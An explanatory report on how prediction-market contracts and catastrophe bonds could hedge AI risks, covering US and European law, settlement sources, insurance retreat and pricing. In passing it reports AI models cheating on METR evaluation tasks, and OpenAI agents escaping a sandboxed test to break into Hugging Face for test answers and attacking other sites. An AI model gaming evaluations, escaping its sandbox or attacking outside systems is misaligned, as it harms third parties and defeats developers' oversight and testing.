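Many states argue that a contract on a football game is a sports bet, whatever the exchange calls it. Kalshi replies that its contracts are swaps and that Congress gave the CFTC "exclusive jurisdiction" over swaps traded on registered exchanges. If Kalshi is right, federal law preempts, or overrides, state gambling law for these contracts.

New Jersey tried to enforce its gambling laws against the exchange Kalshi. In April 2026, the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers the state, sided with Kalshi in *KalshiEX v. Flaherty*. The court said Congress had created the CFTC and amended the law "to do away with the patchwork of state regulations", a passage the CFTC quoted in its June proposal.

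The law professor Vladeck (2026) writes in *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess* that three appeals courts had split two to one by early November. Tupikova (2026) reports in *Gaming Regulator Groups Urge the Supreme Court to Hear New Jersey's Kalshi Case* that gaming regulators complain the same Kalshi contract is exempt from state law in New Jersey but subject to it elsewhere.

New Jersey asked the Supreme Court to take the case on September 2 (NPR, *New Jersey asks Supreme Court to resolve fight over Kalshi's future*, 2026). Ohio, 38 other states, the District of Columbia, the National Football League and a Native American tribe supported the request in October (Tupikova, *39 States, the Cabazon Band and the NFL Ask the Supreme Court*, 2026). On December 7 Kalshi asked the justices to wait, citing CFTC rules finalized three days earlier that explicitly put sports contracts under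 federal jurisdiction (Yang, *Kalshi Asks Supreme Court to Delay Review of Prediction Markets Case*).

In late October, Utah prosecutors went as far as charging Kalshi and its two co-founders with felonies. Vladeck notes that the CFTC had sued Utah a day earlier to stop the state from enforcing its gambling laws against the company.

The states have a good argument that a broad definition of a swap would also cover casino games. A spin of a roulette wheel has financial consequences, at least for the casino and the player. If that is enough to make a contract a swap, Congress unintentionally gave the CFTC authority over casino gambling in 2010. The agency tried to answer this argument in October 2026 with two rules, which VitalLaw's *CFTC* (2026) summarizes. An interim final rule excludes casino games and sportsbook wagers from the definition, and a companion proposal would include event contracts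 on sports, politics, culture and the weather. The CFTC points out that a casino sets its own prices and bets against its customers, who generally cannot resell their bets, and that no clearing house guarantees payment.

These differences are real, but the exclusion depends on who supervises the seller and whether the trade is made on an organized exchange. It could therefore cover one of two bets with identical payoffs and not the other, and a court might doubt that Congress intended this. A 2024 Supreme Court decision freed courts from having to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, so the new rules may not settle the question.

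### What a loss for the exchanges would mean for AI contracts

The damage would depend on the court's reasoning. A court might hold that the result of a football game has too little economic consequence to support a swap. That would probably not affect B, C and D, because a halt to AI training, a regional blackout and $10 billion of insured losses all have obvious economic consequences. A would be a little less secure. A surprising METR result might move billions of dollars of investment, but a skeptical judge could compare it to a sports score.

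A ruling that states can enforce their gambling laws even against swaps would be much worse. New York's penal code, for example, defines gambling to include staking something of value on "a future contingent event not under his control or influence". Read literally, this definition covers all five contracts. An exchange might have to seek licenses state by state or block customers in many states. A national utility might then be unable to buy enough protection because many potential sellers could no longer trade.

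Hedgers would have a decent defense. In 1905 the Supreme Court refused to treat grain merchants' hedging as mere wagering, and a utility protecting itself against a blackout is doing something similar. But most of the sellers would be speculators. Some states, including Illinois and Kentucky, also let gamblers sue to recover their losses. After a blackout, sellers in those states might try to recover their 95 cents just when the utility needed the money.

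Exchanges could also suffer indirectly, because sports make up most of Kalshi's trading, and without that revenue the company would have less money to design AI contracts and attract traders to them. Policing could decrease too. Lawyers at the firm Debevoise warn in Law360's *How 'Swap' Fight Underpins Prediction Market Enforcement* that federal enforcement authority depends on whether event contracts are swaps. Exchanges might preserve some of that authority by structuring the contracts as futures, which the CFTC also regulates.

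### New protections for individual traders

On December 3, 2026, the CFTC proposed rules to protect individual traders, citing their growing numbers (Newsroom America, *CFTC Seeks Public Comment on Rule Amendments to Strengthen Retail Trader Protections*, 2026). The rules would make exchanges liable for marketing by third parties and give a registered broker a role when individuals clear their trades directly (Tupikova, *CFTC Proposes Marketing and Incentive Rules for Exchanges*, 2026). If an influencer promoted contract E by promising a 20-to-1 payout on a catastrophe, the exchange might be liable.

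The proposal also covers incentive programs, according to CoinLab's *CFTC proposes new retail investor protections rule* (2026). These programs could matter more for AI contracts than for sports contracts because few people would want to trade D every day, so an exchange might need to pay trading firms to keep quoting prices. Strict limits on those payments could leave the market empty, but limits on bonuses for individual customers would do little harm. The public has 60 days to comment.

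*Why Prediction Markets and Securities Markets Require Different Regulatory Priorities* (Macey and Enriques, 2026) counts at least eight bills on prediction markets before Congress. Most would extend some version of securities insider-trading rules to these markets. For AI contracts, this would mainly restrict developers' employees and others with advance knowledge of a model's abilities or failures. Macey and Enriques argue, however, that the case for strict rules in the stock market does not automatically apply to prediction markets.

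### The private route for catastrophe bonds

A catastrophe bond is sold to investors without an exchange listing. The special purpose vehicle that issues it is usually a company in Bermuda or the Cayman Islands. Bermuda licenses these vehicles as a special class of insurer and requires little capital beyond the collateral.

The vehicle sells its bonds privately under Rule 144A, an SEC rule that lets large institutions trade unregistered securities. A buyer generally needs at least $100 million invested in securities, so individuals can usually invest only through funds. The SEC does not review the offering, but its rules against fraud still apply, so a developer that hid a serious incident from investors could be sued.

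The bonds themselves are not swaps, because the statutory definition of a swap excludes any "note, bond, or evidence of indebtedness that is a security". The Special Rule does not apply to them because no CFTC-registered exchange lists them. States do not treat buying debt securities as gambling, even though the bonds' investors are in some sense betting on a disaster. A bond could therefore cover an AI-driven attack like the one in contract C even if the CFTC barred that contract.

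The arrangement needs an extra step when the sponsor is an AI developer instead of an insurer, because the vehicle sells reinsurance, which only an insurer can buy. The developer would first buy a policy from an ordinary insurer or from a captive, an insurance company that it owns. That insurer would then pass the risk to the vehicle. New York's Metropolitan Transportation Authority used its captive this way in 2013 to protect itself against storm surges, after Hurricane Sandy flooded its subway tunnels.

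This works smoothly if the policy covers losses that the developer can prove. If the trigger is a measurement and the developer collects whether or not it lost anything, the contract behind the bond may be a swap. The parties could still sign it privately, because US law lets companies with more than $10 million in assets trade swaps outside an exchange. But if the trigger were an incident at the developer, the contract might be a security-based swap, even though the bonds would not be. In their joint request, the CFTC and SEC also ask how to distinguish a bond from a swap, and suggest looking at whether the terms reflect a lender-borrower relationship. A catastrophe bond has principal, a coupon and a maturity date, so there should be a fairly strong case for treating it as a bond.

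### Britain and the European Union

In Britain, betting exchanges such as Betfair, which match bets between customers, have operated for years under licenses from the Gambling Commission. An AI contract could trade there as a bet. It would be harder to sell as an investment, because in 2019 the Financial Conduct Authority banned the sale to ordinary consumers of binary options, which pay a fixed sum or nothing. The EU's securities regulator imposed a temporary ban in 2018, and national regulators followed with their own. Gambling law differs between EU countries, so an exchange could not rely on one license for the whole bloc. Institutions have more freedom, but the EU's list of financial instruments does not cover every AI event. It includes derivatives on official economic statistics and actuarial measures, which might cover D but probably not A. Britain and the EU also allow fully funded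 vehicles to take on insurance risk and sell securities to investors, so a sponsor could issue an AI catastrophe bond from London or Dublin instead of Bermuda.

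## Writing an AI event that can be settled

Even a lawful contract fails if nobody can tell whether the event happened. The terms must name a settlement source, the body or dataset used to decide the payout. Hurricane bonds can rely on weather stations and long-established surveys of insurers. AI contracts must rely on newer sources, many of which are slow or secret. After an accident, the developer responsible often knows far more than anyone else.

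### Measured capabilities

Contract A depends on METR's estimate of a model's time horizon. METR records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, has the model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results. The curve gives the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* hours:

1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*)

Here *h* is the time horizon, and *b* measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%.

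This method becomes fragile when models can complete most of the longest tasks. Suppose METR's twenty longest tasks each take a person 100 hours and, for simplicity, that *b* is 1 and only these tasks affect the estimate. A model that completes 16 of the twenty has a time horizon of 400 hours. If it completes 18, its time horizon is 900 hours. Whether A pays would then depend on two tasks that are each much shorter than 500 hours.

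METR's real estimates have had similarly wide margins. In February 2026 it put the time horizon of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 98 hours, and warned that the model was near the limit of what the tasks could measure. Changes in method also shift the estimates. A month earlier, after METR added tasks and switched testing software, its estimate for an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, rose from 4 hours 49 minutes to about 5 hours 20 minutes.

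Cheating is another difficulty. METR found that models "routinely attempted to cheat on our hardest evaluation tasks", as Arnold and Llerena (2026) note in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. The time horizon will be longer if METR counts those attempts as successes than if it counts them as failures. Developers can also train their models on tasks that resemble METR's, which might lengthen the time horizon without making the models much better at anything else.

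An exchange could remove most of the ambiguity from A by tightening the terms. The contract could settle on METR's central estimate as first published, regardless of later revisions, and state what happens if METR abandons the measure. The terms should also exclude looser claims, such as the statement in METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) that AI agents could already complete some tasks that would take people weeks. Agents can succeed at some tasks of that length without having a 50% time horizon that long. These changes would prevent arguments about what METR reported, but the estimate would be as noisy as before.

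Public leaderboards update more often. LMArena shows users two anonymous answers to the same question, asks which is better, and ranks models by the votes. In April 2025, Meta submitted a version of Llama 4 that it had tuned for conversation, which ranked second. The version it released to the public ranked about 32nd. In May 2025, LMArena began adjusting its default scores for style, such as the length and formatting of answers, so rankings could change without any change to the models. Leaderboards also measure only how models compare with each other, so the ranking might stay the same even if every model became twice as capable.

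### The AI contracts that exchanges have listed

Kalshi and Polymarket have both listed monthly contracts on which company has the top model on LMArena. The rules leave little to argue about. Polymarket's specify the page, display setting and time of day for reading the score, and they break ties alphabetically by company name, so Google would beat xAI. The tie-break is arbitrary, but every trader knows it in advance.

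Markets in AI contracts have been small. Trading across the exchanges came to roughly $20 million in August 2025, a tiny fraction of that year's trading on prediction markets.

Both exchanges have also listed contracts on whether OpenAI will announce that it has achieved artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. There is no agreed test for that, so the contracts settle based on the announcement, which is easy to verify. But OpenAI could reach the milestone without announcing it, or announce it prematurely to impress investors.

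Ordinary words can cause expensive disputes. In 2025 traders on Polymarket staked more than $200 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit. He appeared in a black jacket and matching trousers, which many news outlets called a suit. Polymarket leaves disputed outcomes to the holders of a cryptocurrency token, and they voted that he had not worn a suit. The phrase "AI-driven attack" in contract C is much more open to dispute than "suit".

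### Reported incidents

An incident contract would ideally settle on a report that the developer must file by law. California, New York and the European Union all require such reports, but traders cannot read them, and the laws may not cover the incidents that traders care about.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The 15-day report need only give the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model.

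The public cannot obtain these reports through records requests. State officials can share them with legislators and the governor, but may redact them first, as CalMatters (2025) reported. The public will get only an annual summary without company names, the first due on January 1, 2027. An exchange could list a contract on the number of incidents in that summary, and the contract would settle without dispute. But the number might be close to zero even after a year of serious break-ins, because so few incidents qualify.

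Arnold and Llerena point out that three of SB 53's four categories of critical safety incident require actual harm. Depending on the category, that means at least a bodily injury, or harm on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Reasonable people could disagree for months about whether an incident meets that standard. Mission Local reported that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said at a hearing in August 2026 that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

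New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and uses the same definition. It shortens the deadline to 72 hours, but its reports are also exempt from public-records requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). The act lets a new state office write rules, according to the law firm summary *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A contract tied to New York's reports should specify what happens if the office changes the reporting requirements during trading.

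The EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable models to report "serious incidents" since August 2025. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. But the reports go to the European Commission's AI Office, not to the public. The legal definition is also a poor fit. It covers "serious harm to property", which seems to mean physical objects, so many cyberattacks might not count, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. The Commission's guidelines do include serious cybersecurity breaches but are not binding.

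California may improve its definition, as the governor has ordered officials to recommend changes. LawAI proposes requiring developers to report any autonomous cyberattack by a model and any case in which a model circumvents its developer's controls, whether or not harm results. Both are observable, so they are better triggers than "materially increased catastrophic risk". LawAI would also let the state investigate incidents and publish its findings, which would help traders more than a broader duty to file confidential reports.

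Contracts could instead be settled using public databases. Editors of the AI Incident Database collect and sort news reports, while the OECD runs a monitor that scans the news automatically. Anyone can check either one, but they include only what journalists or other members of the public notice. Editors must also decide whether ten stories describe one incident or several, and that decision could determine whether a contract on the number of entries pays out.

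Half of contract C's trigger would be easy to verify. American utilities must report major outages to the Department of Energy within hours, so everyone would soon know whether a million customers had lost power. Finding out whether AI drove the attack could take far longer. The NotPetya malware spread around the world in June 2017, but the US government didn't publicly blame Russia until February 2018, and it was only identifying the attacker, not the tools used.

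### Official acts

The trigger in contract B, a federal halt to AI training, would probably be the easiest of the five to verify. Congress publishes the laws it passes, and the government publishes most orders of this kind, so both sides of the trade could usually read the text and check the date.

The exchange would still need to draft B carefully. If an order exempted military contractors, it would not halt "all" training. A judge might suspend the order after ten days, so the halt would not last the required 30. The government might also cap the computing power developers can use, which could stop frontier training without mentioning it.

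Informal pressure is harder to include. In April 2026 the Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called in leading banks to discuss the dangers of Claude Mythos, a new Anthropic model. The announcement of Mythos also led top AI companies to voluntarily restrict their own models more tightly, according to Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026). Officials and developers were clearly alarmed, but neither the meeting nor the restrictions would have counted under a contract like B, because neither was an order or a law.

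An exchange could settle contracts on smaller official acts, such as a subpoena, a recall or a lawsuit by a state attorney general. These happen more often than national bans and are almost as easy to verify. But an attorney general can decide not to sue, perhaps because the office is short of staff or the company agrees to a private settlement.

### Court awards and industry losses

A bond could pay when a court orders a developer to compensate victims. AI Frontiers points out that this trigger is likely to be accurate but slow. The drug company Merck suffered heavy losses from the NotPetya cyberattack in 2017, and its insurers refused to pay, arguing that the attack was an act of war. A New Jersey appeals court ruled for Merck in May 2023, and the parties settled in January 2024, before the state's highest court decided the case. A three-year bond issued on the day of the attack would have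 matured in 2020, more than three years before the settlement.

The sponsor could write the bond so that the vehicle keeps the investors' money until the litigation ends, but investors would want to be paid for the wait. Settlements are a further problem because they usually end a case without a finding of fault. If settlements don't trigger the bond, many genuine disasters never will, but if they do, a developer that sponsored the bond could settle generously at the bond investors' expense.

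A trigger based on total losses doesn't require deciding who is at fault. After a natural disaster in the United States, PCS surveys insurers and publishes an estimate of the industry's losses, which many catastrophe bonds use as their trigger. The estimates may change for months, but insurers know which claims to include because a hurricane has a date and a path.

Contract D, on insured losses attributed to AI, has no such boundary. AI may be the cause of a loss, the tool someone used to inflict it, the product that failed, or part of the background, as Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*. They call it "silent-AI exposure" when such a loss falls under a policy written without AI in mind. If criminals use a fake video of an executive to steal money, the victim might claim on a crime policy. A law firm that submits a brief with citations invented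 by a chatbot might claim on its professional negligence policy. Someone adding up the industry's losses might not learn that AI played a part in either.

Suppose criminals use AI to choose targets and write convincing emails, then cause $12 billion of insured losses with ordinary ransomware. D would pay if it counted every loss in which AI played a part. If it counted only losses that could not have happened without AI, someone would have to guess how much damage the criminals could have done without it. If it counted only claims on policies that name AI, the total might be a few hundred million dollars, because most victims would claim on ordinary cyber insurance.

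D would also become less sensitive if insurers withdrew from the market. Leung and colleagues found that some insurers now sell AI cover while others are adding exclusions for AI. If exclusions became standard, insured losses could fall while the damage grew. A contract on total economic damage would avoid this, but that damage is harder to measure than claims.

The US Treasury might be able to help by collecting data on actual losses involving AI. Each year it requires most terrorism insurers to estimate what an imaginary attack would cost them, and at least 90% respond, according to Carpenter and colleagues. It could make a similar request for AI losses. It would first have to define "involving", and an imperfect official definition would probably serve traders better than letting each insurer use its own.

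### When a Hugging Face contract would have paid

A real incident shows how much the settlement source matters. Leaving aside whether the CFTC would allow it, suppose that an exchange had listed this contract for each month of 2026:

*The contract pays $1 if an AI agent enters an outside organization's computer systems without permission during the month, and no person told it to attack that organization. The agent's developer or the organization must publicly confirm both facts within 30 days after the month ends.*

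In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. Some of the AI agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the answers to the test. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. This established that the break-in had happened, but not whether a criminal had sent the agent. On July 21 OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible and had acted in ways it did not anticipate. The July contract would therefore have paid on July 21, based on OpenAI's announcement.

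Sellers might have objected that OpenAI had told the agents to hack. That argument would probably have failed under the contract's wording, because nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face. If the contract had said "without instructions to hack", the sellers would have had a much better case.

If OpenAI had not disclosed the incident, the contract might well have expired on August 30 without paying. Arnold and Llerena doubt that state law required the disclosure. SB 53 may not have applied to the main model involved. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and LawAI notes that public data do not show whether this model exceeded that threshold.

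The known facts also changed after OpenAI's announcement. On August 26 METR reported that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, whereas earlier accounts had suggested one or two, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). If the contract had required more than 100 agents, it would have looked worthless for five weeks and then paid four days before its deadline. Mission Local reported that the investigators had agreed with OpenAI not to examine how well the company's safeguards worked or how it responded, so their findings could not have settled a contract on whether OpenAI had been careless.

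Other triggers would have led to different results:

| Trigger | Would it have paid by early December 2026? |
|---|---|
| The developer must report the incident under SB 53 | No. A state official said on August 10 that it "did not meet the threshold" |
| A state sues the developer over the incident | Yes, on November 16, when California sued OpenAI |
| A court holds the developer liable | Not yet |
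| The incident causes more than $1 billion of insured losses | No. The known financial harm was limited |

LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) covers the lawsuit, which came almost four months after OpenAI's announcement. The lawsuit would have given the exchange a dated public document, but Hugging Face would have needed money for repairs in July.

### Who gets paid, and who gets hurt

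The monthly contract might settle correctly and still be a poor hedge. The table shows how it would have worked for four buyers. AI agents attacked three of them in 2026.

| Buyer | What happened | Payout | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July | Yes | Hit |
| RubyGems, a public library of software packages | OpenAI's agents flooded it with hundreds of packages in May | Probably not. OpenAI's role emerged too late, and anyone may upload packages | Miss |
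| The owner of a German website | AI agents hijacked the site in May | No. The press linked the attack to OpenAI only months later | Miss |
| A hospital that does not use Hugging Face | Nothing happened to it in July | Yes | False payout |

Even the contract that would have paid out would have covered the loss only approximately, because the payout would have been the same whatever the repairs cost. According to KQED, it was also unclear in July whether the attackers had taken customers' data, so the company could not have known how much protection it needed.

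The exchange could reduce the misses by allowing a year for confirmation instead of 30 days. That might have covered the German website, but sellers would have had to keep their collateral locked up for longer. The exchange could also count any harmful activity by an AI agent, which would cover RubyGems. But then a trivial event, such as an agent posting spam on a hobby forum, might trigger the full payout. To avoid paying the hospital, the exchange would have to require proof of loss, which would make the contract more like insurance.

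### Clean settlement and close tracking

AI Frontiers suggests combining triggers to get both speed and accuracy. The bond's money would go into escrow when monitors detected a specified technical failure, and victims would receive it once a court confirmed liability. In the Hugging Face case, the money could have gone into escrow on July 21 and would still be there in December, so the victim would know it was set aside but couldn't spend it. The bond could release a small part immediately and the rest after the judgment, though investors would then want a way to recover the first payment if the developer won.

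The triggers closest to the danger are the hardest to verify, however the contract is worded. Contract C covers the kind of harm people fear, but someone has to work out what caused the blackout. Contract A measures something that may come before the harm, and two test results could decide it. Contracts on official acts, such as B, are the easiest to settle but track the danger least closely. A president could sign the order in B after a year without a serious incident, or refuse to sign it after a disaster, and in either case traders would have almost nothing to dispute.

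## Who would buy protection, and who would sell it

An AI disaster or a sudden ban on training would cost developers, insurers, lenders and many ordinary businesses a lot of money. For most of them, payouts from Contracts A to D would only roughly match their losses, and anyone who needed hundreds of millions of dollars of protection would struggle to find enough sellers. Insurers normally bear risks like these, but many tried to get rid of AI risk in 2026.

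### AI insurance in 2026

Insurers are now excluding "silent" AI exposure, the AI risks that their older policies neither named nor ruled out. Since January 2026 they have been able to exclude generative AI from general liability policies with a standard clause from the Insurance Services Office, which drafts policy language for the US industry. More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026), a paper for the think tank CSIS. State regulators have approved over 80% of insurers' requests, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that by November the exclusions were also spreading through professional liability policies.

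The insurer W. R. Berkley proposed a very broad exclusion for claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. A customer might lose its cover merely because a plaintiff alleged that a chatbot had played a part. Other insurers may only want the option to exclude AI claims. AIG filed for an exclusion but said it had no current plans to use it.

A few specialists are instead expanding AI coverage. Armilla raised the limit on its AI liability policy to $25 million in January, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers up to $50 million. Allen puts the most coverage a customer can buy in this market at $25 million to $50 million. That would easily cover a law firm's liability for citations its chatbot invented, but it would fall far short of a developer's liability for causing a regional blackout.

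Insurers especially fear many claims arriving at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that they cannot afford a mistake by an AI provider that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses". An insurer with 10,000 policies, each with a 1% annual chance of a $1 million claim, expects to pay $100 million a year. If the claims are independent, the total will rarely exceed $130 million. But if every customer relies on the same AI model, and claims arise only when that model fails, the insurer has a 99% chance of paying nothing each year and a 1% chance of paying $10 billion. The average cost is the same, but the insurer needs nearly 80 times as much money on hand to cover the worst case.

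Leung and colleagues found no product that covers this kind of loss across many insurers. Insurers also have little claims history to help them set a premium. The journalist Matthew Sellers describes a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which companies that only use AI barely appear (*Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, 2026).

The Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, surveyed 600 corporate insurance buyers in 2025. More than 90% said they needed protection against AI risks, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it, though that might not buy much protection against a catastrophe.

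### What developers carry

OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, and its insurance did not cover the full amount (Sellers, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, 2026). In that filing, made in October for its planned sale of shares to the public, Anthropic warned that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, 2026) and that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophe (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026).

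A developer's existing policies might pay nothing for the blackout in contract C. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, considers it "all but guaranteed" that these policies exclude war-like acts and failures of critical infrastructure. (Trout works at AIUC, which sells AI insurance.) Contract C could fill part of this gap, although it would also pay the developer when a rival's model caused the blackout. Contract B would help a developer pay the rent on its idle chips if the government halted training for a month.

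Developers can also buy insurance from a captive, which is an insurer that they own. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly explored this. But unless the captive passes the risk to someone else, the developer still pays for its own losses.

The developers least able to pay for a disaster may also have the weakest reason to buy protection. Suppose a developer with $10 billion of assets faces $40 billion of legal claims after a blackout, and its shareholders lose everything. If it had bought $5 billion of contract C, the payout would go to the victims, and the shareholders would still have nothing. Economists call such a company "judgment-proof".

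Trout tests this idea against a liability of $20 billion, which he thinks is the most commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each pay that themselves, but he doubts that smaller developers could. Anthropic has grown a lot since he wrote. Its revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). But it reported a net loss of $80.7 billion, so it might still find a $20 billion judgment very hard to pay. Lawmakers or large customers might have to require such developers to buy cover.

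### Insurers, customers, lenders and governments

**Insurers** are the most natural buyers of contract D. A July 2026 report by AIUC, written with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, estimated that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in policies whose premiums don't account for it. An insurer that expects to pay 2% of the world's AI claims might buy $200 million of D, which is 2% of the $10 billion trigger. However, it would receive nothing if the total were $9.9 billion. A combination of contracts with triggers at $5 billion, $10 billion and $20 billion would fit its losses better.

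Reinsurance has another advantage over D. When an insurer buys reinsurance, regulators let it hold less capital, so it can sell more policies. Cole Mayer of Aon thinks regulators are unlikely to give event contracts the same credit at present, according to Insurance Journal's *Predicting the Insurability of Prediction Markets* (2026). An insurer can also exclude AI when a policy comes up for renewal, which costs much less than buying D but leaves its customers with the risk.

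**Businesses that depend on one model** would get little help from any of the four contracts. A hospital group might pay a developer $400,000 a year and lose $6 million when the model fails for a week. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to the previous twelve months' fees, so under similar terms the hospitals could recover at most $400,000. Contract B covers a halt to training, during which existing models could keep running. Contract C covers power cuts, and Contract D pays only if losses reach $10 billion worldwide. The hospitals would probably do better to keep a second developer's model as a backup.

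**Lenders to data centers** would be more interested in B. A long halt to training could leave expensive chips idle and reduce the value of the property behind a loan. A lender can already buy a credit default swap, which pays if a borrower defaults for any reason. Investors bought these swaps on Oracle in late 2025 as they became nervous about its borrowing for AI. The swap matches the lender's loss more closely, because a borrower might easily survive a 30-day halt. But a company that exists only to own one data center usually has no actively traded swaps, so its lenders might consider B.

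**Governments** would have different needs. A city that lost power would want money within days for generators and shelters. Brown (2025) argues in *Disaster Insurance Applications of Forecast Contracts* that contracts like C suit cities because they pay out quickly and cities can spend the money on anything. The federal government needs C less because it can borrow cheaply after a disaster. It also shouldn't trade B, since it would decide whether to order the halt.

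Contract A would give little protection even to a software company that fears that AI agents will replace its product, because the company's sales would depend on what customers did, not on METR's estimate.

### Hedging with shares and options

Someone who fears a halt to training could instead bet against AI shares. In a short sale, a trader borrows shares, sells them, and hopes to buy them back for less. If a chipmaker's shares fell by half after a halt, a $100 million short position would gain $50 million. But if the AI boom continued and the shares doubled, it would lose $100 million. A put option, which is the right to sell a share at a fixed price, limits the loss to the price of the option.

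Options on the largest AI companies trade in far greater amounts than any AI event contract, so they are probably the best existing hedge against the event in B. They are less useful for C. An attack on the grid might hardly affect chipmakers, and their shares could rise if utilities bought more AI for defense. The buyer of a put also pays for protection against recessions, price wars and disappointing sales, which a utility may not need. Betting against a particular developer may also be impossible. When EconoTimes reported on Anthropic's planned listing in October, the company could not yet sell its shares to the public.

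### Why sellers would charge more than for a hurricane

Most of the likely sellers of protection already own shares. This matters little for hurricanes, which, as Brown points out, are unrelated to the business cycle. Investors like catastrophe bonds partly because the bonds usually hold their value when the stock market falls.

An AI disaster might force sellers to pay out on the protection just as their stock investments lose value. Companies that build AI or supply its hardware make up roughly a third of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies, and their share prices can move suddenly on AI news. On January 27, 2025, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a capable model that had apparently been cheap to train. That release was good news for people who use AI, so a disaster followed by strict regulation might cause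 considerably larger losses.

A fund that owns $1 billion of shares and sells $50 million of protection against a hurricane would still have about $950 million if the hurricane struck. If it sold the same protection against an AI disaster that also pushed shares down by 30%, it would have $650 million after the disaster. The fund would want a higher price for the AI risk, even if both disasters were equally likely.

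A standard model in finance gives a rough idea of how much higher. It assumes that an extra dollar becomes more valuable as wealth falls, in proportion to 1 / wealth^γ, where γ measures how much the investor dislikes risk. With γ = 3, a 30% fall in wealth makes a dollar worth *m* = 1 / 0.7³, or about 2.9 times as much. If the chance of the disaster is *p*, the seller of a small number of contracts would ask at least

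*pm* / (*pm* + 1 − *p*).

For a 2% chance, the seller would ask about 5.6 cents, compared with 2 cents for an equally likely hurricane. This price depends heavily on the assumptions. If shares fell by only 10%, the seller would ask about 2.7 cents. An AI catastrophe bond would have a higher yield for the same reason.

The effect differs between the sample contracts, and for A it may even be reversed.

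| Contract pays because | Likely effect on AI shares | Effect on the price sellers ask |
|---|---|---|
| A: METR reports a very long time horizon | Probably a rise, though some software companies could fall | Perhaps lower, because sellers would pay when their other investments were doing well |
| B: the government halts training | A sharp fall | Much higher |
| C: an AI-driven attack causes a blackout | Uncertain, but worse if strict regulation follows | Somewhat higher |
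| D: insured AI losses exceed $10 billion | Perhaps a modest fall, since $10 billion is small compared with the stock market | Slightly higher |

People who gain from the event would sell protection at the lowest price. Brown suggests that hardware stores and roofing contractors could bet against a hurricane, because they lose business in a quiet year. A cybersecurity company might sell contract C, since an attack would bring it new customers. But it would have to deposit 95 cents for every contract sold at 5 cents, long before any new customers arrived. Most companies would probably rather spend that money on their own business.

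### How much protection the market could supply

Prediction markets have grown quickly since 2025, when trading on CFTC-registered exchanges passed $25 billion, most of it on sports. In February 2026 alone, Kalshi and Polymarket together handled more than $18 billion, according to Insurance Journal. This trading volume isn't directly comparable to the $65.5 billion of catastrophe bonds outstanding in mid-2026, which is money that investors have already set aside to cover losses. A contract that changes hands twenty times at 50 cents adds $10 to trading volume but can pay out only $1.

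Most event contracts also trade in amounts far too small for a developer seeking protection against catastrophic AI risk. In a letter to the CFTC, the law professor Ilya Beylin (2026) observed that individual trades are regularly below $100 and that total trading in many contracts never reaches $1 million.

The obstacle becomes clearer in an order book, the list of prices at which people are currently willing to trade. Suppose the offers to sell "yes" on contract C look like this:

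| Price | Contracts for sale | Cost of buying them all |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cents | 20,000 | $1,000 |
| 6 cents | 30,000 | $1,800 |
| 8 cents | 50,000 | $4,000 |
| 12 cents | 100,000 | $12,000 |

A developer that bought every contract on offer would pay $18,800, an average of 9.4 cents per contract, for $200,000 of protection. It would need 1,500 times as much protection to match OpenAI's reported $300 million of insurance.

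More sellers might appear once the price rose. The developer could also negotiate directly with a large trading firm such as Jump Trading or Susquehanna, which already quote prices on prediction markets. But firms like these generally try to make many small profits without holding a large position, so they would want to pass the risk to somebody else.

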